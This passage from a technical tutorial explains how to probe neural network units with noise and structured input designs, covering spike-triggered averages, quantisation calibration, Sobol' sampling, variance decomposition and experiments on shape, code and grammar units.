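The average points in exactly the direction of the weights, whatever $b$ and $s$ are, provided that the unit sometimes fires. Neuroscientists usually divide the sum of the weighted inputs by the sum of the activations, which gives the *spike-triggered average*. This changes the length of the vector but not its direction. If $b=0$, the spike-triggered average has a length of about $1.25s$ however large the weights are, so its length does not show how strongly the unit responds.

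The number of samples needed grows with the number of inputs. For a ReLU unit with $b=0$ and $d$ inputs, the cosine similarity between the true weights and the estimate from $n$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{1+2d/n}$. For a 28 by 28 image, where $d=784$, the similarity is 0.62 with 1,000 samples, 0.93 with 10,000 and 0.999 with a million. For a 224 by 224 colour image, where $d=150{,}528$, it is only 0.88 with a million samples. Units that rarely fire on noise need more samples to reach the same similarity.

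A unit deep in a network has no single weight vector over the inputs. Its slope differs from one region of the input space to another, and the noise average weights each region by how often noise lands in it. Take a unit with one input that computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,-x)+10\max(0,\,x-4).$$

With $s=1$, the average slope is −0.5 because the noise almost never exceeds 4. A researcher would conclude that the activation falls as $x$ rises. But real inputs may be close to 5, where the slope is 10. With $s=4$, the average slope is 1.09, so its sign depends on the choice of variance. Researchers can instead add noise to a real input. Stein's lemma then gives the average slope near that input, which is often more informative than the average around a blank image.

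### Units that compute a square

The spike-triggered average fails completely for a unit that computes $f(x)=(w\cdot x)^2$. The unit's gradient is $2(w\cdot x)w$, which averages to zero because $w\cdot x$ is positive as often as it is negative. An input and its opposite produce the same activation, so they cancel in the spike-triggered average.

The covariance of the inputs still contains the answer. Suppose $w$ has length 1, and weight each noise input by the unit's activation. The weighted variance in the direction of $w$ is

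$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^4]}{\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^2]}=\frac{3s^4}{s^2}=3s^2,$$

while in every perpendicular direction it is still $s^2$. The direction with the largest variance is therefore $w$, or equally $-w$, which gives the same unit. To find it, the researcher computes the weighted covariance matrix and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) compares the spike-triggered average with the leading direction of the covariance on units with known filters. For a unit whose response rises with $w\cdot x$, the spike-triggered average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter. For a unit that responds equally to opposite inputs, that correlation was only 0.061, but the leading direction of the covariance had a correlation of 0.989 with the true filter.

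Directions with unusually low variance are informative too. For example, if a unit fires only when $x_1$ is near 0, the inputs that activate it vary less than usual in $x_1$. In general, *Single neuron computation* (Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall) shows that the directions whose variance changes span the features the unit depends on. The eigenvectors need not match individual features. If a unit computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the inputs that activate it have equal variance in every direction of the $x_1$–$x_2$ plane, so the method recovers the plane but no particular axes within it.

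Both methods can miss some effects of the inputs on a unit. If a unit computes $x_1x_2x_3$, the average and the covariance are the same as for a unit whose output doesn't depend on its inputs.

### Correlated and non-Gaussian inputs

If Gaussian inputs are correlated, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Stein's lemma becomes $\mathbb{E}[xf(x)]=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]$. Each input then gets credit for the effects of the inputs it is correlated with. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, illustrate the problem with a simulated ReLU unit whose weights are 0.3 and −0.15. Suppose that its two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The average then points in the direction of

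$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18\\0.09\end{pmatrix},$$

so the second input seems to excite the unit when it actually inhibits it. Multiplying the average by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects this. With natural images, however, some directions vary much less than others, and the correction greatly magnifies any noise in the estimate along those directions. A common remedy is to leave them out, at the cost of learning nothing about them.

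Removing the correlations is not enough if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Lesica and colleagues also tested the unit on independent inputs from an exponential distribution. If these inputs have mean 0, the estimate points in the direction of (0.3, −0.055), so it understates the inhibitory weight by almost two thirds. The correction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't help, because the inputs are already uncorrelated. Giving more weight to inputs that are rare compared with others of the same length corrects the error, but this requires estimating how common each input is, which is difficult in high dimensions.

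Uniform noise can also distort weight estimates. For example, a unit that outputs $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-2)$, with both inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, fires only near the corner where both inputs are high. The estimated weights have a ratio of 2 to 1.71 instead of the true 2 to 1. Gaussian noise would give the correct ratio. The error shrinks if the unit adds up many inputs with similar weights, because their sum is then close to Gaussian.

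### A million noise images

The most thorough application of these ideas to image classifiers is by Borji and Lin. Their digit classifier, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, had a test accuracy of 99.2%. They used it to classify a million white noise images, then averaged the images separately for each predicted digit. This is the same calculation as a spike-triggered average, with the predicted digit in place of a unit's activation.

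Although the classifier labelled most of the noise as 8, the averages for 0 to 7 were mostly easy to recognise as digits. They began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. When Borji and Lin ran the averages through the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled as a 2.

To measure how much information the averages contained, the pair used them as templates and assigned each test image to the template with which it had the largest dot product. They then repeated this using the average training image of each class as its template. Chance accuracy is 10% in both columns.

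| Source of the templates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Noise built from Gabor wavelets | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Average training images | 63.1% | 28.7% |

The noise templates did better than chance but lost most of what the digit classifier had learned. Their appearance did not predict their accuracy well. Templates from a logistic regression classifier did not look like digits, but reached 47.6% accuracy. That classifier has one layer of weights, so it is closer to the case in which noise recovers the weights exactly. Even so, using its actual weights as templates gave 83.8%.

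Borji and Lin made more structured noise from Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes with various positions, sizes and orientations. They described every training image as a sum of 960 wavelets, found the main ways in which the sums varied, and combined these at random. The resulting images still looked like noise but had some of the statistics of digits. On MNIST, this raised the accuracy of the templates by almost 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it lowered the accuracy by two points, probably because the photographs aren't centred and aligned as the digits are, so averaging blurs out most of the added structure.

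Structured noise can still miss parts of a classifier's behaviour. The network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, labelled 484,047 of the million Gabor noise images as bags, 203 as trainers and 3 as sandals, so the template for sandals was an average of three images.

The problem was much worse for ImageNet, where ResNet152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet assigned all million images to a single class. The best templates, from ResNet152, classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. To save computing time, Borji and Lin used noise images of 32 by 32 pixels on networks trained with images of 224 by 224, so some of the empty classes may be due to the size of the noise images rather than their content.

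Borji and Lin also applied spike-triggered averaging to individual units. In the first layer, the filters recovered from noise matched the trained weights, as Stein's lemma predicts. In deeper layers, the averages showed structures such as oriented edges, but there is no single set of true weights to compare them with. Some filters in the CIFAR-10 network were dead, since a ReLU unit that never fires on noise gives an average of zero. They therefore replaced the ReLUs in the convolutional layers with tanh, which always has some slope, so the filters recovered for CIFAR-10 come from a modified network.

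### Why noise covers so little

Random images in high dimensions are almost interchangeable, even in a sample of a million. If a noise input has $d$ independent Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its squared length has mean $ds^2$ and standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{2d}$. Its length is therefore close to $s\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7s$ in any number of dimensions. With $s=1$, images of 28 by 28 pixels have lengths of $28\pm0.7$, and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have lengths of $388\pm0.7$. Nearly all the samples lie in a thin shell, and none are close to its centre.

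Other overall properties hardly vary either. If the pixel values of the larger images are uniform between 0 and 1, each image's average brightness varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0007, so a million such images would include no dark or bright ones. The correlation between horizontally adjacent pixels in one colour channel is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. In photographs it is often above 0.9, so it is practically impossible for noise to resemble a photograph even in this one respect.

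As a result, noise reaches only a small part of a unit's activation range. If a unit computes $w\cdot x$, its activation on noise has a standard deviation of $s\lVert w\rVert$, and the largest of a million activations is about 4.9 times that. A real image with the same length as the noise and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the weights produces an activation of $0.5\sqrt d$ standard deviations. This is 14 for the small image and 194 for the large one, far more than any realistic number of noise samples would produce.

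Noise also seems to produce less variety inside networks. In *Beyond Similarity Entropy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. They compared every patch's vector with every other and calculated the rank of the resulting similarity matrix, which measures how many independent directions the vectors cover. Gaussian noise tended to give lower ranks than real images. This makes sense because patches of noise have different pixels but the same statistics, and they contain no objects to tell them apart.

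### Activation ranges on noise and real data

Engineers who compress networks have tested whether random inputs produce realistic activations. *Quantisation* makes a network smaller by storing its numbers as low-precision integers. To quantise activations, engineers first estimate their range by running the network on a few *calibration* inputs. A range that is too narrow cuts off large activations, and one that is too wide makes small activations indistinguishable. The accuracy of the quantised network is therefore an indirect test of whether the calibration inputs produced realistic activations.

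Gaussian noise fails this test badly in vision transformers. Tong, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DFQ-ViT*, quantised five models to 8 bits, using 16 images for calibration, and measured their accuracy on ImageNet:

| Model | Before quantisation | Calibrated on real images | Calibrated on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.1% | 71.4% | 12.3% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 76.4% | 22.4% |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 78.9% | 20.5% |
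| Swin-T | 81.4% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.5% | 9.3% |

The results with real images show that eight bits are enough for these models when the ranges are right, so most of the loss comes from the effect of noise on the activations. The table doesn't show whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide.

Gaussian noise causes similar problems in other image models. *D4C* (2025) quantised CLIP, which matches images with text, to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. It reports that calibrating on carefully made synthetic images instead of Gaussian noise raised ImageNet accuracy by 17.9 percentage points in a convolutional version and 32.5 in a transformer version. *ZeroQ* (2020) found that Gaussian inputs did not correctly show which layers of ResNet50 were most sensitive to quantisation.

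Random tokens do much less damage in language models, at least for quantisation. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) calibrated several models on 128 strings of 2,048 uniformly sampled tokens. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.8% accuracy on a set of standard tasks before quantisation. Quantising its weights to 4 bits with a method called AWQ reduced this to 66.9% when calibrating on web text and 66.0% when calibrating on random tokens.

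Pruning, which removes weights entirely, was more sensitive to the choice of input. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, accuracy was 54.8% with web text and 47.3% with random tokens. With Wanda, it was 49.0% and 44.7%, respectively. Both methods use activations to decide which weights to remove. Random tokens probably make some units look unimportant because they rarely provide the context that activates those units.

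The results also depend on the model. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (Paglieri, Dash and colleagues, 2024) calibrated models on strings of random punctuation. This greatly reduced the performance of OPT 6.7B, an older model, but had almost no effect on newer ones such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The newer models' largest activations occurred in similar places whatever the language of the text, while OPT's varied more. *DuQuant* (2024), which also tried random tokens, suggests that these extreme activations depend more on a model's weights than on the calibration data.

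This is only partly reassuring for someone probing units. A layer's overall range depends mainly on its few largest activations, so it could be similar on random and real text even if most units fire at very different rates. Comparing each unit's firing rate and upper quantiles on both kinds of input would check this directly.

### When random inputs are the better choice

Random inputs are an option when no suitable data exist or the owner won't release them, as with many medical images. Developers also seldom publish the training data of language models, even when they publish the weights. Anyone with the weights can read those of a first-layer unit directly, so noise is more useful when the network is a black box or the unit is deeper. Raw noise is a poor substitute for data when the goal is to find realistic activation ranges. Tong and colleagues had much better results when they started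 from noise and adjusted it until it resembled the images the model is meant to process.

Random inputs can also separate features that are correlated in the data, as when $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If the inputs are independent Gaussian noise, Stein's lemma guarantees that a linear regression of a ReLU unit's output on its inputs will recover the unit's weights up to a scale factor, given enough samples. Noise works less well for a deep unit that responds only to a whole object. For example, it would not show whether a neuron in a chest X-ray model responds to cloudy lungs or to a hospital's markings, because noise contains neither.

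Random inputs can reveal flaws that ordinary test data misses, as one of Borji and Lin's experiments shows. They put a small x-shaped mark in the corner of half the zeros in a digit classifier's training set and labelled those images as 1. The trained network did almost perfectly on clean test images but classified every zero with the mark as a 1. When they averaged noise images by predicted digit, the corner with the mark stood out clearly, whereas the average gradient on clean training images showed only a faint sign of it. The noise images were unlikely to contain the complete mark, but the method still worked because each pixel of the mark made a "1" slightly more likely by itself.

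Random sampling can cover the whole input space when the network has only a few inputs, as in a controller that reads three sensors. Dividing each sensor's range into ten parts gives 1,000 cells, and 10,000 uniform samples will probably reach all of them. With ten sensors there are 10 billion cells, and the same 10,000 samples can reach at most one in a million. Even with three sensors, coverage is uneven. Each cell gets ten samples on average, but by chance some get three or fewer and others more than 18.

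## Structured designs: grids, space-filling samples and controlled factors

Random sampling leaves gaps by chance, even when a network has only three inputs. Planning the inputs can prevent these gaps and can also separate factors that always occur together in real data. The factors may be the network's raw inputs, such as sensor readings or pixels, or properties that a person would name, such as the curvature of a shape or whether a noun is plural.

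### Grids and space-filling samples

The simplest design is a full grid, which includes every combination of a few chosen levels of each factor. With five levels per factor, a grid has 125 inputs for three factors and 9,765,625 for ten. Even with two levels per pixel, a full grid of 28 by 28 images would contain about $10^{236}$ inputs.

A grid also wastes many of its inputs. If a unit responds to only one of the ten factors, those 9,765,625 inputs produce just five different activations. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) explains why grid methods do badly in high dimensions. If a function has one continuous derivative, the error in its estimated average shrinks like $n^{-1/s}$ for $n$ points and $s$ factors, so halving the error with ten factors takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many inputs. No other fixed set of points achieves a faster rate for all such functions.

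*Latin hypercube sampling* gives each factor many levels with far fewer inputs than a full grid. To draw 1,000 inputs, the researcher divides each factor's range into 1,000 equal intervals and picks a random value from each. The researcher then shuffles each factor's values separately and combines the first value of every factor into the first input, the second values into the second, and so on. This covers each factor's range evenly, but may not cover combinations of factors evenly. With four inputs and two factors, for example, 2 of the 24 possible pairings put all four inputs along a diagonal of the square formed by the two ranges.

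A *Sobol' sequence* also spreads combinations of factors evenly. For the first factor, the sequence begins 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.625, 0.375, 0.875, so new values keep filling the gaps between earlier ones. These values come from counting in binary and reversing the digits after the point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal. Each further factor mixes the binary digits in a different way. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) illustrates the method with 16 points in a square whose sides represent two factors. Each cell of a 4 by 4 grid contains exactly one point, and so does each strip when the square is cut into 16 strips in either direction. A Latin hypercube guarantees this only for the strips.

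Sobol' sequences are also easier to extend than a Latin hypercube, whose size the researcher must choose at the start, because new points can be added without discarding the old ones. But Sobol' sequences work best when the number of points is a power of 2, and Owen warns that 1,000 points can give a worse estimate than 512. Dropping the first few points can also make the estimate worse.

The table compares how quickly the error in an estimated average, such as a unit's mean activation, shrinks with the number of inputs $n$.

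| Inputs | Error shrinks roughly like | Increase in inputs for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Sobol' | $n^{-1}$ | 10 times |
| Scrambled Sobol', smooth function | $n^{-3/2}$ | 4.6 times |

*Scrambling* randomises the digits of the points while keeping the points evenly spread. A researcher can scramble the same points ten times, make ten estimates and judge the error from how much they differ. Owen tried this on five engineering formulas with 6 to 10 inputs, using ten scrambled sets of 1,024 points. The variance of the estimate was 3.4 to about 2 million times lower than with the same number of random points.

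Activation statistics will rarely achieve the fastest convergence rate because the functions being averaged are not smooth. A firing rate is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit fires, and ReLUs put kinks in the activation itself. For any function with finite variance, scrambled points still do better than random ones once there are enough of them, and with fewer points they can do only a limited amount worse.

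### Why the advantage shrinks

Kucherenko and colleagues measured convergence on several test functions by fitting the error to $n^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster convergence.

| Test function | Factors | Random | Latin hypercube | Sobol' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few factors dominate | 360 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| All factors matter, weak interactions | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| All factors matter, strong interactions | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

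How factors combine matters more than how many there are. Factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of another. If a function is close to a sum of separate effects, the points only need to cover each factor evenly. If it depends on pairs of factors, the points need to cover the pairs evenly, and if it depends on ten factors jointly, they need to cover all ten dimensions evenly. Even one point for every combination of "high" and "low" takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ points for ten factors and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

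A unit that responds to dogs depends on thousands of pixels jointly, so it is much more like the last row than the first. Spreading points evenly over pixel space doesn't help much, because nearly all the resulting images still look like noise. Space-filling designs are more useful for a controller with a few sensors, or for images that a program draws from a few settings, such as size, position and contrast. The settings can also follow non-uniform distributions, because transforming each coordinate separately turns an even spread over a cube into an even spread over, say, independent Gaussians.

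### Splitting the variance among factors

A design with independent factors also lets the researcher calculate how much each factor contributes to a unit's response. *Variance decomposition* writes the activation as a sum of separate contributions. With three factors, the sum is

$$f=f_0+f_1+f_2+f_3+f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{23}+f_{123},$$

where $f_0$ is the mean activation. The *main effect* $f_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and is the average activation at a given value of $x_1$, minus $f_0$. The term $f_{12}$ is whatever $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute together beyond their main effects, and $f_{123}$ is what remains for all three together. If the factors are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. Dividing each variance by the total gives the *Sobol' indices*.

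Take a unit that computes $f=x_1+x_2x_3$, with each factor uniform between −1 and 1. A factor's variance is 1/3, and the variance of the product of two of them is 1/9. The total is therefore 4/9, of which

$$S_1=\frac{1/3}{4/9}=75\%,\qquad S_{23}=\frac{1/9}{4/9}=25\%.$$

Neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ has a main effect, because raising $x_2$ increases the activation when $x_3$ is positive and decreases it by the same amount when $x_3$ is negative.

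Kucherenko and colleagues cite a result by Stein that, in large samples, Latin hypercube sampling removes the error due to main effects and leaves the error due to interactions. For the unit in this example, this cuts the variance of the estimated mean to a quarter, so 1,000 inputs estimate the mean about as precisely as 4,000 random ones. For a unit that computes only $x_2x_3$, Latin hypercube sampling gives no improvement.

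Changing one factor at a time from the centre of the cube, the obvious way to look for important factors, finds $x_1$ but misses $x_2$ and $x_3$. Each of these two is varied while the other is held at 0, so their product stays at 0 and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores both.

Repeating the procedure from many random starting points solves the problem. Each time, the researcher changes $x_2$ to a new random value and keeps the other two factors fixed. The activation changes by $x_3$ times the change in $x_2$, and half the average squared change is 1/9, or 25% of the variance. This share is the *total index* of $x_2$, which includes its main effect and every interaction that involves it. The total indices of the three factors are 75%, 25% and 25%. They sum to more than 100% because the interaction counts for both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

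These percentages are activation statistics, so they depend on the inputs too. On the eight corners of the cube, where every factor is −1 or 1, $x_1$ and the interaction each explain 50% of the variance. On a grid with the levels −1, 0 and 1, $x_1$ explains 60% and the interaction 40%.

Leaving out part of a grid can make effects impossible to separate. Four of the eight corners satisfy $x_1=x_2x_3$. Any two of the factors are still uncorrelated on those corners, but the unit's output is always $2x_1$, so the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ looks like part of the effect of $x_1$.

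The usual decomposition assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose instead that $x_3$ always equals $x_2$. The interaction becomes $x_2^2$, which could equally be a main effect of $x_2$ or of $x_3$. When each factor's share of the variance is calculated separately, the three shares are 79%, 21% and 21%, which add up to 121%. No analysis of these inputs can determine whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ matters. A researcher can make the factors independent in a design, but they will often be correlated in deployment. The shares then describe the unit's behaviour under the design and may be quite different from the shares in deployment.

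### Factors that people can name

Most structured experiments on image and language models vary a few meaningful properties of the input instead of varying the raw input directly. Experiments on the early layers of image models often use *gratings*, which are striped patterns. Twelve orientations, eight stripe widths and four positions make 384 images, enough to find the stripes that activate a unit most strongly. Other experiments use shapes drawn from a formula, or photographs with an object added or removed. For text, a researcher can fill the slots of a sentence template or write *minimal pairs*, which are sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps".

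The main reason to do this is to separate causes that occur together in data. Suppose that 95% of the photographs of planes in a dataset show sky, compared with 20% of the other photographs. A unit that responds only to sky will fire on 95% of the planes and 20% of everything else, so it will look like a fairly good plane detector. *Crossing* the two factors means including every combination of them:

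| Image | Sky unit | Plane unit | Unit for planes in the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in the sky | fires | fires | fires |
| Plane in a hangar | silent | fires | silent |
| Empty sky | fires | silent | silent |
| Empty hangar | silent | silent | silent |

With equal numbers of each kind of image, adding a plane has no average effect on the sky unit. The third unit shows an interaction, because a plane makes it fire only if there is sky. The same method would work for the chest X-ray neuron that Yan and colleagues imagine. A researcher would put the hospital's markings on some scans of clear lungs and some of cloudy lungs, and leave them off the others. Edits can leave traces that a network responds to, so it's best to edit the images in every group, for example by pasting planes into skies as well as hangars.

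### Simple shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied a design from neuroscience to AlexNet, an image classifier. Neurophysiologists had used 51 simple closed shapes to study V4, an area midway through the monkey visual system. The team showed AlexNet these shapes in white on black, each at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. They recorded the responses of 22,096 units to every image.

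They then fitted a model in which a unit prefers a certain curvature at a certain place on the outline. Each point $j$ on the outline of shape $i$ has an angular position $a_{ij}$ around the shape's centre and a curvature $c_{ij}$, from −1 for a sharp dent to 1 for a sharp point. The predicted response is

$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right].$$

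Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the preferred curvature and position, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ are the tolerances around them, and $k$ sets the scale. Only the point that best matches the preference affects the prediction. For each unit, the team tried all 65,536 combinations of 16 values for each of the four preference and tolerance parameters, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's activations.

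The model fitted AlexNet about as well as it fitted the monkeys' neurons. The median correlation was 0.48 for 109 V4 neurons and somewhat higher for each of AlexNet's second to eighth layers, though correcting for noise in the neural recordings would put the neurons slightly ahead. Pospisil and colleagues compare whole distributions and don't count the trained units that pass a cutoff, but in a network with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the images, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model can't fit just any set of responses. The comparison leaves out units that responded to too few shapes. About 13% of AlexNet's units responded to none of the shapes, and another 7% responded to only one image.

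A model can fit a unit's responses well and still describe the unit wrongly. One second-layer unit's responses had a correlation of 0.78 with a model that responds most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. When the team moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes had almost no correlation with its responses to the same shapes at the centre. In photographs, it responded to lines at a particular angle, including lines in textures. Adding position as a factor showed that the unit did not respond to the curvature of objects in general, which the centred shapes alone could not have shown.

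The team also compared the shapes with 50,000 photographs. For the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons, they divided each unit's highest activation on a photograph by its highest activation on a shape. The average ratio was about 2 in layers 2 to 4, between 4 and 5 in layers 6 and 7, and more than 8 in layer 8. Part of this gap may come from the numbers of images, since the largest of 50,000 activations will usually exceed the largest of 362. But the numbers were the same for every layer, so they probably don't explain why the gap grows with depth. Units in later layers seem to need texture, colour or background, which the shapes lacked, as well as the right outline.

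The shapes were still informative about those units. In the output layer, the units for ping-pong balls and golf balls responded more strongly to shapes with rounded tops. The units for wolves and foxes responded more strongly to shapes with a dent between two upward points, like a pair of ears. Neuroscientists have long debated artificial versus natural stimuli, and Pospisil and colleagues cite these results as evidence that artificial stimuli can reveal an important part of what a unit responds to.

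In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) used a smaller set of 64 shapes with more explicit contrasts, such as between curved and straight-edged versions of the same irregular shapes. They measured how differently each pair of shapes activated the units in a layer, and compared the result with recordings from 119 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. Across three networks, the correlation peaked at around 0.60, in deep convolutional layers of the two VGG networks. It was lower in the same layers of untrained networks. This shows that a layer as a whole distinguishes shapes much as the neurons do, but it does not show what any single unit responds to.

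### Keywords and constructs in Python

Some units in a language model that reads the Python statement `break` might respond to leaving a loop, or only to the word "break". It is hard to tell which from real code, because the keyword and the construct nearly always occur together. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) separated them in a small eight-layer model trained on Python, using 63,800 generated prompts for 106 concepts: 43 syntactic constructs, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `list`.

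Each prompt combined one construct with one object. The generator also varied the names of variables, the surrounding code, and whether the snippet was inside a function or a class. A unit counted as active if the size of its activation at the last token passed a threshold. It was assigned to a construct if it was active in a minimum share of the 50 prompts for each pairing of that construct with an object. This rule excludes units that respond to an object such as `print` regardless of the construct. Wilam tried nine combinations of thresholds, and all 106 concepts had some units under each combination.

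A second set of prompts, called *checker prompts*, separated words from constructs. These contain the keyword where it has no grammatical role, such as in a comment, quoted text or the variable name `breakdown_count`. Units that were active for the construct but not for the checker prompts counted as "concept-only". In one layer, at the strictest thresholds, they made up 10 of the 16 units for six simple statements such as `break` and `import`, 32 of the 55 for 18 more complex constructs, and none of the 36 for built-in objects.

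The paper's headline figure of 62.5% comes from the first of these results and is easy to misread. Averaged over constructs and layers, the concept-only share was between 1.6% and 9.9%, depending on the thresholds, compared with 0.3% to 2.4% for built-in objects. So most of the units that Wilam found for a construct also responded to the bare keyword, though constructs consistently had more concept-only units than objects.

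The checker prompts could also differ from the main ones in other ways, such as length. The published examples are single lines, while the main prompts can include whole functions, so a unit that responds to longer code might count as concept-only. But such units should also have appeared for built-in objects, and at the strictest thresholds they did not. The crossing also seems to be incomplete, which is a more serious problem. Forty-three constructs and 63 objects make 2,709 pairs, but 63,800 prompts at 50 per pair cover only 1,276. If the missing pairs follow a pattern, some constructs and objects will occur together more than others. Wilam also did not switch any units off, so the study cannot show whether the model uses them to process the constructs.

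### Minimal pairs for grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) switched units off. To choose them, they used BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon and each of seven language models, they recorded every unit's activation at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then selected the 1% of units whose activation size differed most between the two kinds of sentence, relative to its variability.

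To test whether the selection depended on the particular sentences, they split each set of pairs in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to about 1%, so template wording or a few erratic units cannot explain the agreement between halves.

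Switching off the selected units reduced the models' accuracy on new pairs by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The drop varied widely between models and was 20.9% in Gemma but 0.8% in DeepSeek. With 5% of units switched off instead of 1%, random units did nearly as much damage as selected ones (12.7% against 15.2%).

Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other and only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models. But in a control, they replaced a noun or verb with an odd but grammatical alternative, and the units that responded to this change had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, only slightly less than the overlap between some kinds of agreement. Part of the overlap between kinds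 of agreement may therefore come from a response to any unexpected word.

### The designer's hypothesis

A design can only reveal effects of the factors that it varies. White shapes on black can't show that a unit responds to colour, and a pair of sentences that differ only in grammar can't show that a unit responds to sarcasm. A design can also miss an effect if it tests too few levels of a factor. If a unit responds most to four objects and less to fewer or more, comparing one object with eight could show no difference.

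The analysis can impose the same kind of limit. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that selecting number neurons by their linear correlation with number finds only those whose activation steadily rises or falls. To find neurons that peak at a particular number, it fits a curve instead. It also reports that the selection method affected a comparison between languages. With one method, switching off "Chinese neurons" had a significantly selective effect in all 17 models tested, while switching off "English neurons" did so in only 5. With another method, both effects were significant in 7 of 9 models.

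A researcher can get hypotheses from data and use a design only to test them. Top-activating photographs might suggest that a unit detects planes, and images that vary the plane and the sky independently can then show whether it responds to the sky. If the designed inputs never activate the unit as strongly as ordinary data do, the design is probably missing something, as with AlexNet's later layers. Varying everything else at random, as Wilam did with variable names, also helps, because an effect that persists is less likely to depend on one particular setting.

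Templates may also produce sentences that don't resemble any of the model's usual input. BLiMP's sentences are generated automatically, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their selection of units on three other collections, including one of naturally occurring sentences. The units they found overlapped with those from BLiMP significantly more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that the units are not specific to BLiMP's templates, although it covers only two kinds of phenomena. For a new template, an easier first check is to write several versions and see whether the effect has the same direction in each.

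### Too few inputs per condition

Crossing factors divides the inputs among many conditions, which can leave very few in each. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) re-examined a well-known claim that a network trained to recognise objects develops a sense of number by itself. The original experiment used pictures of 1 to 30 dots. To make sure that units responded to number and not to the dots' size or density, the experimenters crossed 16 numbers with three styles of picture, including one that kept the total area of the dots constant. They used seven images per combination, or 336 images to test 37,632 units.

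A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers ($p<0.01$) but not between styles, with no significant interaction between the two factors. By this rule, 9.6% of the units were number-selective. The figure fell to about 2% when Zhang and Wu used 20 images per combination, and to zero with 80. In a network with random weights, 12.8% of the units were number-selective with seven images per combination, more than in the trained network.

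The rule explains much of this because it requires two results to be *non*-significant, which is more likely with a small sample. Suppose the variance between styles is 1% of the variance between images within a combination. With seven images per combination, the test would detect this difference only about 16% of the time, so most such units would appear insensitive to style. With 80 images per combination, the test would almost always detect it.

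Zhang and Wu conclude that the network has no number-selective units. Their results show that the original evidence was weak, but do not quite rule out such units. With enough images, the rule would reject even a unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to style. Zhang and Wu also trained a network to count dots. About 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination, so the rule can find number-selective units when their selectivity is strong enough.

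A variance decomposition would avoid the problem by estimating how much of each unit's variance comes from number, style and their interaction, with margins of error. More images would then make the estimates more precise instead of changing which units qualify. Running the same analysis on an untrained network takes little extra work and shows how many "selective" units the method finds without training.

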